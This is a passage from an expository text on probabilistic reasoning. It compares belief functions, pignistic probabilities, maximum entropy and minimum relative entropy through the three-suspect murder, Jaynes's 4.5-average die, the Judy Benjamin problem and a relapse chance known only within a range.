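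Smets and Kennes find even odds on the killer's sex adequate but accept that others may prefer two to one on Mary. Smets later listed "the Peter, Paul and Mary Saga" among the toy examples that don't lead to clear conclusions. He also shared some of the critics' worries about careless use. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* quotes him as saying that applying Dempster's rule blindly can be "very dangerous indeed".

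### Betting before and after the alibi

The dispute is harder to treat as a matter of taste when the judge has to bet. Before the alibi, the judge's pignistic probabilities are 0.5 for Mary and 0.25 for each man. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet on whether Paul or Mary is guilty, to be called off if Peter is. Smets and Kennes would have the judge condition the pignistic probabilities in the ordinary way, which gives Mary 2/3. After the alibi, they would have the judge condition the belief function first and then compute new pignistic probabilities, which gives Mary 1/2.

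They call these hypothetical and factual conditioning, and point out that Frank Ramsey drew a similar distinction in 1931. Ramsey observed that the odds someone would accept on P, in a bet valid only if Q is true, may differ from their belief in P once they know Q, because learning Q might change their opinions for psychological reasons. But his point about how people may behave doesn't show that a rational judge should plan to behave that way.

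A bookmaker who knows the judge's method can exploit the shift. Before anyone checks the alibi, the bookmaker sells the judge a $12 ticket that pays $24 if Mary is guilty and a $3 ticket that pays $12 if Peter is guilty. Both prices are fair by the judge's probabilities. If Peter turns out to have an alibi, the bookmaker buys back the Mary ticket for $12, which the judge now considers a fair price.

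| | Peter has an alibi | Peter has no alibi |
|---|---|---|
| Price of both tickets | −$15 | −$15 |
| Resale of the Mary ticket | +$12 | $0 |
| Payout on the Peter ticket | $0 | +$12 |
| Total for the judge | −$3 | −$3 |

The judge loses $3 either way. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a *Dutch book*, or a *dynamic Dutch book* if the loss depends on a change of belief over time. The guard in the power plant lost money by using two different lists of possibilities for the same bet, whereas the judge has a single list and shortens it only when the alibi rules Peter out.

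Smets and Kennes reply that nobody can construct a set of bets in which a fact is known for some bets and unknown for others. Once the judge knows about the alibi, it applies to every bet. Smets also wrote a paper on the problem in 1993. His annotated list of publications, *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, gives it a title beginning "No Dutch Book can be built against the TBM" (the transferable belief model).

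The reply works for bets that the judge places at the same time. It doesn't cover a ticket that the judge buys on Monday and sells on Tuesday, after the news arrives, which ordinary markets allow. A judge who anticipated the scheme could refuse the first two tickets, but then 0.5 and 0.25 would not be the odds at which the judge was willing to bet. Given those opening prices, the judge can rule out a sure loss only by valuing the Mary ticket at $16 after the alibi, which means giving Mary the Bayesian probability of 2/3.

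## A die whose average is known

The best-known example of maximum entropy starts from an average, whereas the evidence in the murder and the problems before it supported or excluded sets of possibilities. In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, Jaynes described a die that someone had tossed very many times. The average was 4.5 spots per toss, compared with about 3.5 for a fair die. Jaynes asked what probability we should give each face on the next toss.

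### From an average to six probabilities

Jaynes treated the average as a constraint on the probabilities, so that the expected number of spots on the next toss has to be 4.5. The task is then to find the six numbers with the highest entropy that add up to 1 and have this expected value. Lagrange's method attaches an unknown multiplier to each constraint, here α and λ, and looks for the point where the slope of the whole expression is zero:

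$$-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i-\alpha\Bigl(\sum_i p_i-1\Bigr)-\lambda\Bigl(\sum_i i\,p_i-4.5\Bigr)$$

Differentiating with respect to pᵢ gives −ln pᵢ − 1 − α − λi = 0, so

$$p_i=\frac{e^{-\lambda i}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{k=1}^{6}e^{-\lambda k}$$

Each face is therefore e^(−λ) times as probable as the face with one fewer spot. For an average of 4.5, this factor is about 1.449, and faces 1 to 6 have probabilities 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

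To check that this is the maximum, take any other distribution q with an average of 4.5. The inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, with x = pᵢ/qᵢ, gives

$$H(q)\;\le\;-\sum_i q_i\ln p_i\;=\;\ln Z+4.5\lambda$$

The right-hand side is the same for every q with this average and equals the entropy of p, about 2.33 bits. So no distribution with this average has higher entropy than p.

The same derivation works for any quantity whose expected value we know. With several such quantities, the exponent has one term for each. If the quantity is the energy of a physical system, the result is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics. In *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, van Enk (2014) thinks Jaynes meant the die as an innocent illustration of that earlier success in physics.

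### What the average guarantees

If we know only that a die's average is 4.5, the probability p of a six could be anything from 0 to 0.7. It is 0 if the die lands only on four and five, equally often. It is highest if all the remaining probability is on one, in which case 6p + (1 − p) = 4.5, so p = 0.7.

We can find the lowest probability of any set in the same way, by making everything outside it as probable as possible. For "five or six", the outside faces are one to four. They can take the most probability if it is all on four and the remainder is on six, which gives 4p + 6(1 − p) = 4.5 and p = 0.75. "Five or six" therefore has a probability of at least 0.25. Subtracting the masses already inside each set turns these lower bounds into masses:

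| Set of faces | Lowest probability | Mass already inside | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.075 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.175 |

The masses add up to 1 and none is negative, so the bounds form a belief function. (Lower bounds don't always do so.) Dividing each mass equally gives the pignistic probabilities:

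| Face | Range the average allows | Pignistic probability | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.066 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.375 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.196 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.875 | 0.290 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.255 | 0.347 |

The two columns disagree about the best bet, which is five under the pignistic rule and six under maximum entropy. The pignistic probabilities also have an average of 4.325. This is easy to check, because equal division puts the average of each set at its midpoint:

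$$0.25(5.5)+0.25(5)+0.125(4.5)+0.075(4)+0.125(2.5)+0.175(3)=4.325$$

This belief function does not preserve the one thing we knew about the die, that its average is 4.5. The average is a single equation linking all six probabilities, while a belief function records a separate bound for each set of faces. Many distributions satisfy every bound but not the equation. Assigning each mass to the lowest face in its set gives an average of 3.075, and assigning each to the highest gives 5.575. Even a fair die satisfies all the bounds. For instance, it gives "four, five or six" a probability of 0.5, which is exactly the minimum. Applying maximum entropy to this belief function would therefore give every face 1/6, the same result as having no information about the average.

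The loss comes from translating the average into beliefs about sets. Minimal commitment doesn't contribute to it, because the bounds already fix the belief in every set. In the car problem, maximum entropy was the rule that needed a translation and lost information through it.

If we try to keep the average by requiring the pignistic probabilities to average 4.5, there is no least committed belief function. For example, we could put all the mass on {3, 4, 5, 6}, or put 0.6 on the whole frame and 0.4 on six. The first makes a three fully plausible and a one impossible, while the second gives both a plausibility of 0.6. A least committed answer would have to make each face at least as plausible as either of these does, so it would give plausibility 1 to the faces from three to six and at least 0.6 to one and two. All its mass would then be on sets containing three to six, and some of those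 sets would also contain one or two, which would pull the average below 4.5. Keeping the whole credal set does preserve the average, and the case for doing that appears in the discussion of a chance known only to lie within a range.

### Counting sequences

Maximum entropy therefore fits evidence like a known average more naturally than minimal commitment does. Jaynes also argued that its answer is typical of the sequences of rolls that could have produced the average.

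Take 20 tosses with a total of 90. Ten fours and ten fives would give that total, and they can come in 184,756 different orders. So would one one, two twos, two threes, three fours, five fives and seven sixes, which is close to Jaynes's probabilities. Those tosses can come in about 168 billion orders. In general, if fᵢ is the fraction of N tosses that show face i, the number of sequences is

$$\frac{N!}{\prod_i (N f_i)!}\approx e^{N H(f)}$$

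The approximation leaves out a factor that shrinks no faster than a power of N, so the exponential factor outweighs it when N is large. Nearly all the sequences that average 4.5 then have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy distribution.

Grove, Halpern and Koller, in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, extend this argument to a logical language for stating general facts and statistics. Their *random-worlds method* lists every possible arrangement of N individuals and their properties, and gives equal probability to each arrangement that fits what we know. The degree of belief in a statement is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of those arrangements in which the statement is true.

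In their example, about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, about 25% of all patients have blue eyes, and Eric has jaundice. The method gives a degree of belief of 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis. It treats hepatitis and blue eyes as independent, so it gives 0.2 that he has both. They prove that such answers match maximum entropy when the knowledge concerns properties of single individuals, only one distribution has the highest entropy, and some technical conditions hold. If the individuals are tosses of the die and their average is about 4.5, the degree of belief that a particular toss is a six approaches 0.347.

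The theorem is more general than an earlier one by Paris and Vencovská, but Grove and colleagues stress that it has limits. They suspect that the connection to maximum entropy disappears once the knowledge includes relations between individuals, such as who infected whom. The connection can also fail without relations. Suppose we know only that the share of people with some property is at most about 30% or at least about 70%. The probability we assign to one person having the property can then be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on how precisely we read each "about".

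A more serious problem is that counting every sequence as equally likely is the same as assuming that the die is fair and the tosses are independent. On that assumption, an average of 4.5 over a very large number of tosses was extremely unlikely, and the next toss still has a probability of 1/6 for each face. Jaynes asked about the next toss, but the figure of 0.347 applies to a toss picked from those that produced the average. Porta Mana (2009) points out in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* that the most rigorous proofs of this kind don't cover tosses outside that group.

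A defender can include the next toss in the population whose average is 4.5. That is reasonable if we think the die is loaded and will stay loaded. But that assumption is hard to combine with an argument that gets its numbers by treating the die as fair, and some further principle has to justify including the next toss.

### Consistency requirements

John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered such a principle in 1980. Their guiding idea was that if a problem can be solved in two ways, both should give the same answer. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list the requirements in a form that suits a finite set of possibilities:

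- The answer is unique.
- Relabelling the possibilities doesn't matter.
- Treating separate groups of possibilities one at a time gives the same result as treating them together.
- Treating independent systems separately, with independent evidence about each, gives the same result as treating them jointly.
- With no evidence, the answer is the uniform distribution.

Shore and Johnson concluded that only Shannon's entropy, or a measure that ranks distributions in the same order, meets all five. Jos Uffink later showed that a whole family does. For any positive q, we can maximise

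$$U_q(P)=\Bigl(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}$$

and Shannon's entropy corresponds to the limit as q approaches 1. With q = 2, the rule is to make the sum of the squared probabilities as small as possible. *Introduction to Logical Entropy* defends the same choice, on the ground that it gives the distribution closest to uniform in ordinary distance (*Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy*, 2021). For an average of 4.5, the probabilities then rise in equal steps from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six.

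The gap in the original proof concerns the fourth requirement. Shore and Johnson assumed that if the evidence contains no information about a connection between two systems, their joint probabilities must be products. Suppose we know only that each of two coins lands heads with probability 0.7. Shannon's entropy makes the coins independent, as it did the two witnesses, so the probability of two heads is 0.49. With q = 2, that probability is 0.45, so one coin's landing heads makes the other slightly less likely to. Both answers keep each coin's probability of heads at 0.7.

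Jizba and Korbel object that not knowing whether systems are connected is different from knowing that they are not. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) concludes that Shannon's answer is not maximally noncommittal when nobody knows whether the systems are independent. Both *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) and *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) accept that the original requirements allow Uffink's whole family of entropies.

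On the other side, *Maximum Entropy* (2009) argues that a requirement about systems we know to be independent is enough to single out Shannon's entropy, if the same measure must be used for every problem. This argument doesn't justify using Shannon's entropy for two unfamiliar coins, because it takes a rule for systems we know to be independent and applies it where we don't know whether they are.

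Any single joint distribution must assign a probability to two heads, and the evidence allows any value from 0.4 to 0.7. If we must choose one, 0.49 is easier to defend than 0.45, which implies a negative correlation that nobody has observed.

Paris and Vencovská avoid the hidden assumption by stating independence as a separate principle. They proved in 1990 that, of the rules for choosing one distribution from linear constraints, only maximum entropy satisfies a list of common-sense principles. One principle is that a rule should never give probability 0 to something the evidence leaves open. Choosing q = 2 violates this principle, because for an average of 5 it gives ones and twos probability 0, while Shannon's entropy gives them 0.02 and 0.04.

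This is a strong case against the rival entropies but a weaker one against minimal commitment. Shore and Johnson's first requirement is that the answer be unique, and Paris and Vencovská consider only rules that select one distribution. Someone who would rather leave the chance of two heads between 0.4 and 0.7 rejects the theorems' starting assumption.

### From an observed average to an expected one

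In all these arguments, we already have a constraint on the probabilities. For Jaynes's die, we have a record of past tosses and need a rule for turning it into a constraint. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls this a constraint rule. The usual one sets the expected value equal to the observed average. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory and shows that other rules lead to very different probabilities.

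The maximum entropy calculation doesn't use the number of tosses, and the difficulty this causes is clearest in small samples. Porta Mana works through cases with one, two, six, twelve and very many tosses. If a die has been tossed once and the average is 6, maximum entropy makes a six certain on the next toss. If two tosses average 5, neither can have been a one, a two or a three, yet maximum entropy gives those faces a total probability of 0.13. An average of 3.5 from one toss is impossible, but maximum entropy still gives the uniform distribution. Porta Mana finds the predictions for a new toss still too extreme after twelve tosses, but reasonable after very many.

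Jaynes specified a very large number of tosses, so these cases don't refute his answer, but they do show that the rule needs a separate account of how much data is enough. In *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, Cheeseman and Stutz describe the treatment of uncertain constraints as a long-standing mystery and report that Jaynes advocated ignoring the uncertainty and treating observed values as exact.

Williamson has a better answer, because his version of the theory includes a separate norm that requires beliefs to match physical probabilities as far as the evidence reveals them. Maximum entropy applies only after that. A million tosses averaging 4.5 would show that the expected value is close to 4.5. A single six would leave a wide range that still included 3.5, so the probabilities would stay at 1/6. But Jaynes rejected physical probabilities, so he could not defend the constraint in this way.

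Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a different problem in 1971. Suppose we give each face a probability of 1/6 before hearing the die's average, and plan to adopt the maximum-entropy distribution for whatever average we hear. By the laws of probability, our present probabilities should equal the average of our possible future ones, weighted by how likely we think each is.

In the exponential form, the die's probabilities satisfy p₁p₆ = p₃p₄, because 1 + 6 = 3 + 4. When two pairs of numbers have the same product, the pair that is further apart has the larger sum. So for every average except 3.5, "one or six" is more probable than "three or four". With an average of 4.5, their probabilities are 0.40 and 0.28. We now give both events a probability of 1/3. The probabilities we would assign after learning the average, weighted by how likely we think each average is, can match this only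 if we are already certain that the average will be 3.5.

Jaynes replied that a statement about an expected value describes a probability distribution, not an event, so we can't give it a prior probability or condition on it. This defends the rule when the evidence is such a statement. But the average of past tosses is an event, and we could have given it a probability before the die was tossed.

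A Bayesian would condition on that event. van Enk starts from a uniform distribution over all possible sets of chances for the six faces, and updates on an average of 4.5 from an unlimited number of tosses:

| Face | Maximum entropy | Bayesian updating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
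| 5 | 0.240 | 0.262 | 0.146 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.342 | 0.196 |

The two sets of probabilities are close, and van Enk thinks it rather futile to argue over the differences when the standard deviations are so large. The methods differ more when the average is 3.5. Maximum entropy then gives every face 1/6, the same as with no data, while Bayesian updating gives 0.141 each to one and six and 0.193 each to three and four. The higher probabilities for the middle faces at this average offset their lower probabilities at other averages, which is how Bayesian updating avoids Friedman and Shimony's result.

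The standard deviations matter for bets on more than one toss. Two sixes in a row have a probability of 0.342² + 0.196², or about 0.155, whereas squaring 0.342 alone gives 0.117. The probability is higher because an early six is a sign that the die favours sixes. Jaynes accepted that his solution could not supply such figures, saying that it applied to a single toss and implied nothing about frequencies. That limit is fair, but it means that the six probabilities do not fully describe what we should believe about the die.

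Porta Mana finds that Bayesian updating with a different prior can reproduce Jaynes's numbers exactly, provided that the actual tosses far outnumber a large number L that appears in the prior. This prior is proportional to the sequence-counting formula, with the chances replacing the frequencies and L replacing N. It is concentrated near the fair die. Another family of priors, also concentrated there, leads instead to the distribution that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. Porta Mana could not find an intuitive description of the first prior or derive it from simpler assumptions about dice.

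## A soldier told only a conditional chance

Evidence can also constrain only part of a distribution. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) gives the best-known example, which continues the story of Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the film *Private Benjamin*.

During a war game, Judy's patrol gets lost. Half of the area belongs to her own Blue Army and half to the Red Army. Red territory is divided between the Headquarters Company (Red 1) and the Second Company (Red 2). Judy gives Blue a probability of 1/2, and Red 1 and Red 2 a probability of 1/4 each. She then reaches her duty officer by radio. The officer doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but says that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in Red 1. Then the radio gives out. How probable is it now that she is in Blue territory?

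### Staying close to the old probabilities

Judy already has a distribution, so she needs a rule for changing it. The updating form of maximum entropy is *minimum relative entropy*: of the distributions that fit the new evidence, choose the one closest to the old distribution. The *relative entropy* of a new distribution Q with respect to an old one P is

$$D(Q,P)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

D is 0 when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. If P is uniform over n possibilities, D is ln n minus the entropy of Q, so minimising D is the same as maximising entropy. *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference* (Hunter, 2013) therefore treats ordinary maximum entropy as the special case that starts from a uniform distribution. On this view, the problem of the die with an average of 4.5 is how to revise six probabilities of 1/6.

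Van Fraassen gives three reasons for the rule. First, when the evidence makes an event certain, the rule gives the same result as ordinary conditioning. Second, when the evidence gives new probabilities to a set of exclusive possibilities, as when someone glimpses a coloured cloth by candlelight, it gives the same result as *Jeffrey's rule*, which adopts the new probabilities and keeps the proportions within each possibility unchanged. Third, it adds no unwarranted conclusions, provided relative entropy is the right measure of information.

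Let b be Judy's new probability for Blue. The officer's odds then give Red 1 a probability of 3(1 − b)/4 and Red 2 a probability of (1 − b)/4. Putting these into the formula and collecting terms gives

$$D=b\ln 2b+(1-b)\ln 2(1-b)+c\,(1-b),\qquad c=\tfrac34\ln\tfrac32+\tfrac14\ln\tfrac12\approx 0.131$$

The first two terms measure how far Judy has moved from an even split between Blue and Red, and their sum is smallest at b = 1/2. The last term measures the change in the odds within Red from 1:1 to 3:1, weighted by the probability of Red, so making Red less probable reduces it. Setting the slope to zero gives b/(1 − b) = e^c, or about 1.14, so b is about 0.533. Red 1 gets about 0.351 and Red 2 about 0.117.

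More lopsided odds raise Blue further:

| Odds of Red 1 to Red 2 | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.500 |
| 3:1 | 0.533 |
| 7:1 | 0.578 |
| Red 1 certain, if in Red | 0.667 |

### Why the rise looks wrong

The officer gave no opinion on whether Judy was in Red territory, so it's strange that she becomes more confident that she isn't. Van Fraassen put the problem to many seminars and conference audiences. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 2013), a paper from 1997, reports that people overwhelmingly answered that the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2, which leaves 3/8 for Red 1 and 1/8 for Red 2. Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being near the enemy's headquarters was leading Judy into wishful thinking. But odds of 1:3, which would put her further from those headquarters, raise the probability of Blue by the same amount.

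Any odds other than 1:1 raise the probability of Blue. If Judy knows that the officer is about to give her uneven odds, she can predict the rise before she hears them, and arguably she should raise her probability immediately. Friedman and Shimony found the same fault in the treatment of the die. McCutcheon shows in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin* that, under mild assumptions, the fault remains even if the officer also reports whether Blue is still possible.

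According to Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* (2014), Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that minimum relative entropy is not generally a shortcut for a longer Bayesian calculation that includes everything the officer might have said and when. However we fill in those details, conditioning on the message won't generally match the rule. The longer version of *Updating Probabilities* identifies one case where the two nearly match, when the evidence is an average over many trials, so the objection doesn't apply to every use of the rule.

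Grove and Halpern carry out one such longer calculation, in which Blue also has two parts and the officer has a probability for each of the four areas. Judy treats every possible set of four probabilities as equally likely, trusts the officer, and assumes that the officer would only ever report the odds within Red. Under these assumptions, those odds are independent of the officer's probability for Blue, so hearing them leaves Judy's own probability for Blue at 1/2.

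As Grove and Halpern acknowledge, this depends on what "equally likely" means for a continuous quantity, which is the same problem as with the cube. McCutcheon also finds their even spread unrealistic. Under it, the officer is over 390 times as likely to give Blue a probability between 0.267 and 0.268 as one below 0.001, yet any officer with conclusive evidence that Judy was in Red would give a probability below 0.001.

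### The case where the officer is certain

Peter Williams gave the main defence of the rise in Blue's probability, in correspondence with van Fraassen. Suppose the officer says that if Judy is in Red, she is certainly in Red 1. She then learns that she is not in Red 2, and ordinary conditioning raises the probability of Blue to 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. A rule that kept it at 1/2 for odds of 3:1, 100:1 and a million to one would have to jump to 2/3 at certainty. Minimizing relative entropy makes it approach 2/3 smoothly as the odds increase, and van Fraassen came to think that this smoothness might be the start of a justification for the method.

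Grove and Halpern reply that two different messages are easily confused. The message "Red 2 has almost no probability" is more likely to be true if Red as a whole is improbable, so it is evidence for Blue, and in their model it raises the probability of Blue from 1/2 to 2/3. The message "Almost all of Red's probability belongs to Red 1" can be true however probable Red is, and in their model it leaves Blue at 1/2.

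Douven and Romeijn, in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, reply with an everyday example. Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel tomorrow. Marian learns that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, so she tells Sarah that if it rains, they can't have their drinks. Sarah shouldn't conclude that rain has become less likely. Similarly, they argue, Judy has no reason to change her probability for Red when the officer tells her what the chances are if she is in Red.

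McCutcheon shows that this can't be a general policy. An officer who has ruled out Red 2 as Judy's location could also say, "If you aren't in Red 1, you certainly aren't in Red 2." Leaving the probability of the "if" part unchanged would now keep Red 1 at 1/4 and raise Blue to 3/4. With the earlier wording, the same policy kept Blue at 1/2, although the officer had ruled out the same area. McCutcheon thinks the answer in this extreme case should be between 1/2 and 2/3, and that no exact figure is likely to emerge because the story doesn't specify how the officer decides what to report. That seems right, and it leaves little support for 0.533 as the answer to the original problem.

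Vasudevan's *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) defends Judy's use of maximum entropy differently, as a kind of "epistemic charity" in which she assumes that the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant. This may explain when the rule is appropriate, but the assumption is odd here, because the conversation ended when the radio failed.

### Other ways to measure closeness

Relative entropy is not symmetric, so swapping the old and new distributions gives another measure, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). The part that depends on Judy's b is then −½ ln b − ½ ln(1 − b), which is smallest at b = 1/2. This inverse measure gives the answer most people expect. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, point out that it belongs to a large family of measures that all agree with Jeffrey's rule but disagree about Judy. Their general formula gives these results:

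| Measure of closeness | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| Inverse relative entropy | 0.500 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.517 |
| Relative entropy | 0.533 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.556 |

Eva and colleagues defend the inverse measure on grounds of accuracy. If we penalise people by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, Judy should pick, from the distributions that fit the message, the one with the smallest expected penalty by her old probabilities. This distribution minimises the inverse measure. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) instead requires that learning "A is at least as likely as B" should not affect beliefs about anything else, and shows that this requirement, with one further condition, singles out the same measure.

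The inverse measure can't select a distribution in Williams's case, though. Eva and colleagues say that it agrees with conditioning when the officer is certain, but Red 2 then has a new probability of 0, which makes the measure infinite for every distribution that fits the message.

They also accept that a conditional sometimes should change the probability of its "if" part. In their example, a scientist named Lena strongly expects a certain experimental result, and then learns that one of her hypotheses makes the result probable, contrary to an earlier calculation. She should become more confident in the hypothesis. If she strongly expected the opposite result, she should become less confident in it. Their solution is for Lena to decide which way the hypothesis should move and add this as a constraint before minimising anything. (A constraint that its probability must simply rise doesn't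 work as stated, because a smaller rise is always closer to the old distribution.)

For Judy, the added constraint is that the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. Every measure in the table then gives the same answer, and so does Jeffrey's rule, as Douven and Romeijn also observe. But Judy has to decide whether the message is relevant to Blue before she can use any of these rules.

### The message as a belief function

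We can use a belief function to examine what Judy's 1/4 for each part of Red was based on. The officer's conditional belief puts 0.75 on Red 1 and 0.25 on Red 2, assuming that Judy is in Red. Denœux's least committed extension, used earlier to make a conditional belief about a witness unconditional, adds Blue to both sets. The message therefore puts 0.75 on "Red 1 or Blue" and 0.25 on "Red 2 or Blue". By itself, the message gives Blue a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

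We can now combine it with Judy's earlier beliefs by Dempster's rule. Both versions of her beliefs have 0.5 on Blue. The difference is whether the other 0.5 is on Red as a whole or split between its parts:

| Judy's earlier mass | Message: 0.75 on "Red 1 or Blue" | Message: 0.25 on "Red 2 or Blue" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on Blue | 0.375 to Blue | 0.125 to Blue |
| *If undivided:* 0.5 on Red | 0.375 to Red 1 | 0.125 to Red 2 |
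| *If split:* 0.25 on Red 1 | 0.1875 to Red 1 | 0.0625 in conflict |
| *If split:* 0.25 on Red 2 | 0.1875 in conflict | 0.0625 to Red 2 |

The undivided mass produces no conflict, so Blue stays at 0.5, Red 1 gets 0.375 and Red 2 gets 0.125. Van Fraassen's audiences gave the same answer. The split mass produces a conflict of 0.25, and dividing the remaining masses by 0.75 raises Blue to 2/3 and leaves 1/4 for Red 1 and 1/12 for Red 2.

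The murder with three suspects has the same structure, with Blue in place of Mary and the two parts of Red in place of Peter and Paul. Ruling out Red 2 corresponds to Peter's alibi. If the 1/2 on Red is undivided, all of it moves to Red 1, and Blue stays at 1/2 even when the officer is certain. Williams's argument does not work against this calculation, because the probability of Blue does not jump. But anyone who thought that Peter's alibi should make Mary's guilt more likely will also think that ruling out Red 2 should make Blue more likely.

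The answer depends on whether the even split within Red was based on evidence or was a default. In van Fraassen's original story, nobody in the patrol understands the map, and 1/4 for each part is merely the "obvious" choice. The split is even only because Red is listed as two parts, and a cautious Judy would leave the 0.5 undivided until the officer gave her a reason to divide it. In a 1987 retelling, which Grove and Halpern quote, the patrol landed more or less at the centre of the area, which is some evidence for an even split. Minimum relative entropy gives 0.533 in both stories because it uses the probabilities but not the reasons for them.

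Even if Judy's split was evidence, 2/3 is hard to accept. Dempster's rule treats her split and the officer's odds as independent pieces of evidence, which can contradict each other about where in Red she is but can't contradict her being in Blue. The conflict is 0.25 whatever odds the officer gives, so Blue would rise to 2/3 even if the officer said 1:1, which is what Judy already thought. In Bayesian terms, 2/3 would be correct if the officer's evidence was twice as probable with Judy in Blue as it was, on average, with her in Red, but nothing in the story suggests this. If the officer's 3:1 already takes account of where the patrol landed, it should replace Judy's split instead of being combined with it, and Blue again stays at 1/2.

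Judy's probability of 1/2 for Blue could itself be a default. If she has no idea where she is, all her mass starts on the whole map, and Blue has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 both before and after the officer's message. The message still changes her betting odds under Smets's rule, which divides each mass equally among the areas it covers. Suppose she can bet on each of four areas, two in Blue and two in Red. The pignistic probability of Blue is 1/2 before the message. Afterwards, each mass covers both Blue areas but only one Red area, so the probability rises to 2/3.

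## A chance known only to lie within a range

Judy's officer gave her an exact conditional chance, but statistical records often supply only a range. Suppose a hospital's data show only that a patient's chance of relapse is between 0.6 and 0.9. Maximum entropy gives relapse a probability of 0.6, because entropy falls as the probability moves away from 1/2, from 0.971 bits at 0.6 to 0.469 bits at 0.9.

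Out of 100 such patients, we should expect at least 60 to relapse and at least 10 not to, and the data don't determine what happens to the other 30. The least committed belief function that satisfies both minimums puts 0.6 on relapse, 0.1 on no relapse and 0.3 on the whole frame. The pignistic probability of relapse is then 0.6 + 0.3/2 = 0.75, the midpoint of the range.

For a range that starts at 0.6, maximum entropy gives 0.6 whether the range ends at 0.61 or at 1, while the pignistic probability rises from 0.605 to 0.8.

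Someone who keeps the whole credal set reports only that the chance of relapse is between 0.6 and 0.9. The belief and plausibility of relapse are also 0.6 and 0.9, but for Smets the range describes the patient's chance, while the masses describe how strongly the data support each outcome. His *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) deals with this situation, in which a real chance exists but people know it only in part.

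### Williamson's case for a single value

Williamson defends 0.6 with three norms. The structural norm requires degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability, because a bookmaker can guarantee a loss to anyone who breaks them. The evidential norm, introduced in the die example, keeps belief in relapse between 0.6 and 0.9 because the data place the chance in that range. The equivocation norm requires degrees of belief to be otherwise as even as possible, which maximum entropy puts into practice.

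If a person knows only that the chance is either 0.6 or 0.9, the evidential norm also allows any belief between the two. Landes and Masterton (2016), in *Invariant Equivocation*, explain why with a statement whose truth is already settled, so that its chance is 0 or 1. If only 0 and 1 were allowed, a person who had no idea whether the statement was true would have to be certain of it or certain of its negation.

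The first two norms leave the doctor with a range. Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability also stops there, deriving intervals from frequency data without requiring a number inside them. Williamson accepts such intervals as constraints but thinks that stopping there makes inference too weak. Suppose the doctor also wonders whether the patient carries a certain gene and knows nothing about it. The credal set allows "relapse and the gene" any probability from 0 to 0.9, whereas maximum entropy gives it 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This conclusion is stronger, but it depends on giving the gene a probability of 1/2 without any evidence about it.

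Williamson takes his ranges from confidence intervals. If 24 of 32 earlier patients relapsed, the usual approximate 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 0.90. If 240 of 320 relapsed, it narrows to about 0.70 to 0.80, and the recommended belief rises from 0.6 to 0.7. As data accumulate, the belief therefore approaches the observed frequency of 0.75 from the side nearer 1/2, which is sensibly cautious.

But the belief also depends on the confidence level. For the 32 patients, a 90% interval gives 0.62 and a 99% interval gives 0.55. Williamson's instruction is to use the narrowest interval within which one is prepared to infer that the chance lies, so two doctors with the same records can reach different beliefs. The midpoint is 0.75 at every level. (A doctor who has the counts also knows that they fit a chance of 0.75 better than one of 0.6, which the range leaves out. The original problem assumes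 that the hospital reports only the range.)

### Guarding against the worst case

Williamson's main argument for the equivocation norm is about avoidable losses. It rests on a theorem that Grünwald and Dawid trace back at least to Flemming Topsøe in 1979 (*Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, 2004).

Suppose the doctor announces a probability q for relapse. The penalty is −log₂ q if the patient relapses and −log₂(1 − q) if not, so it is heavy for anyone who gave a low probability to what happened. If the true chance is p, the expected loss is

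$$L(p,q)=-p\log_2 q-(1-p)\log_2(1-q)$$

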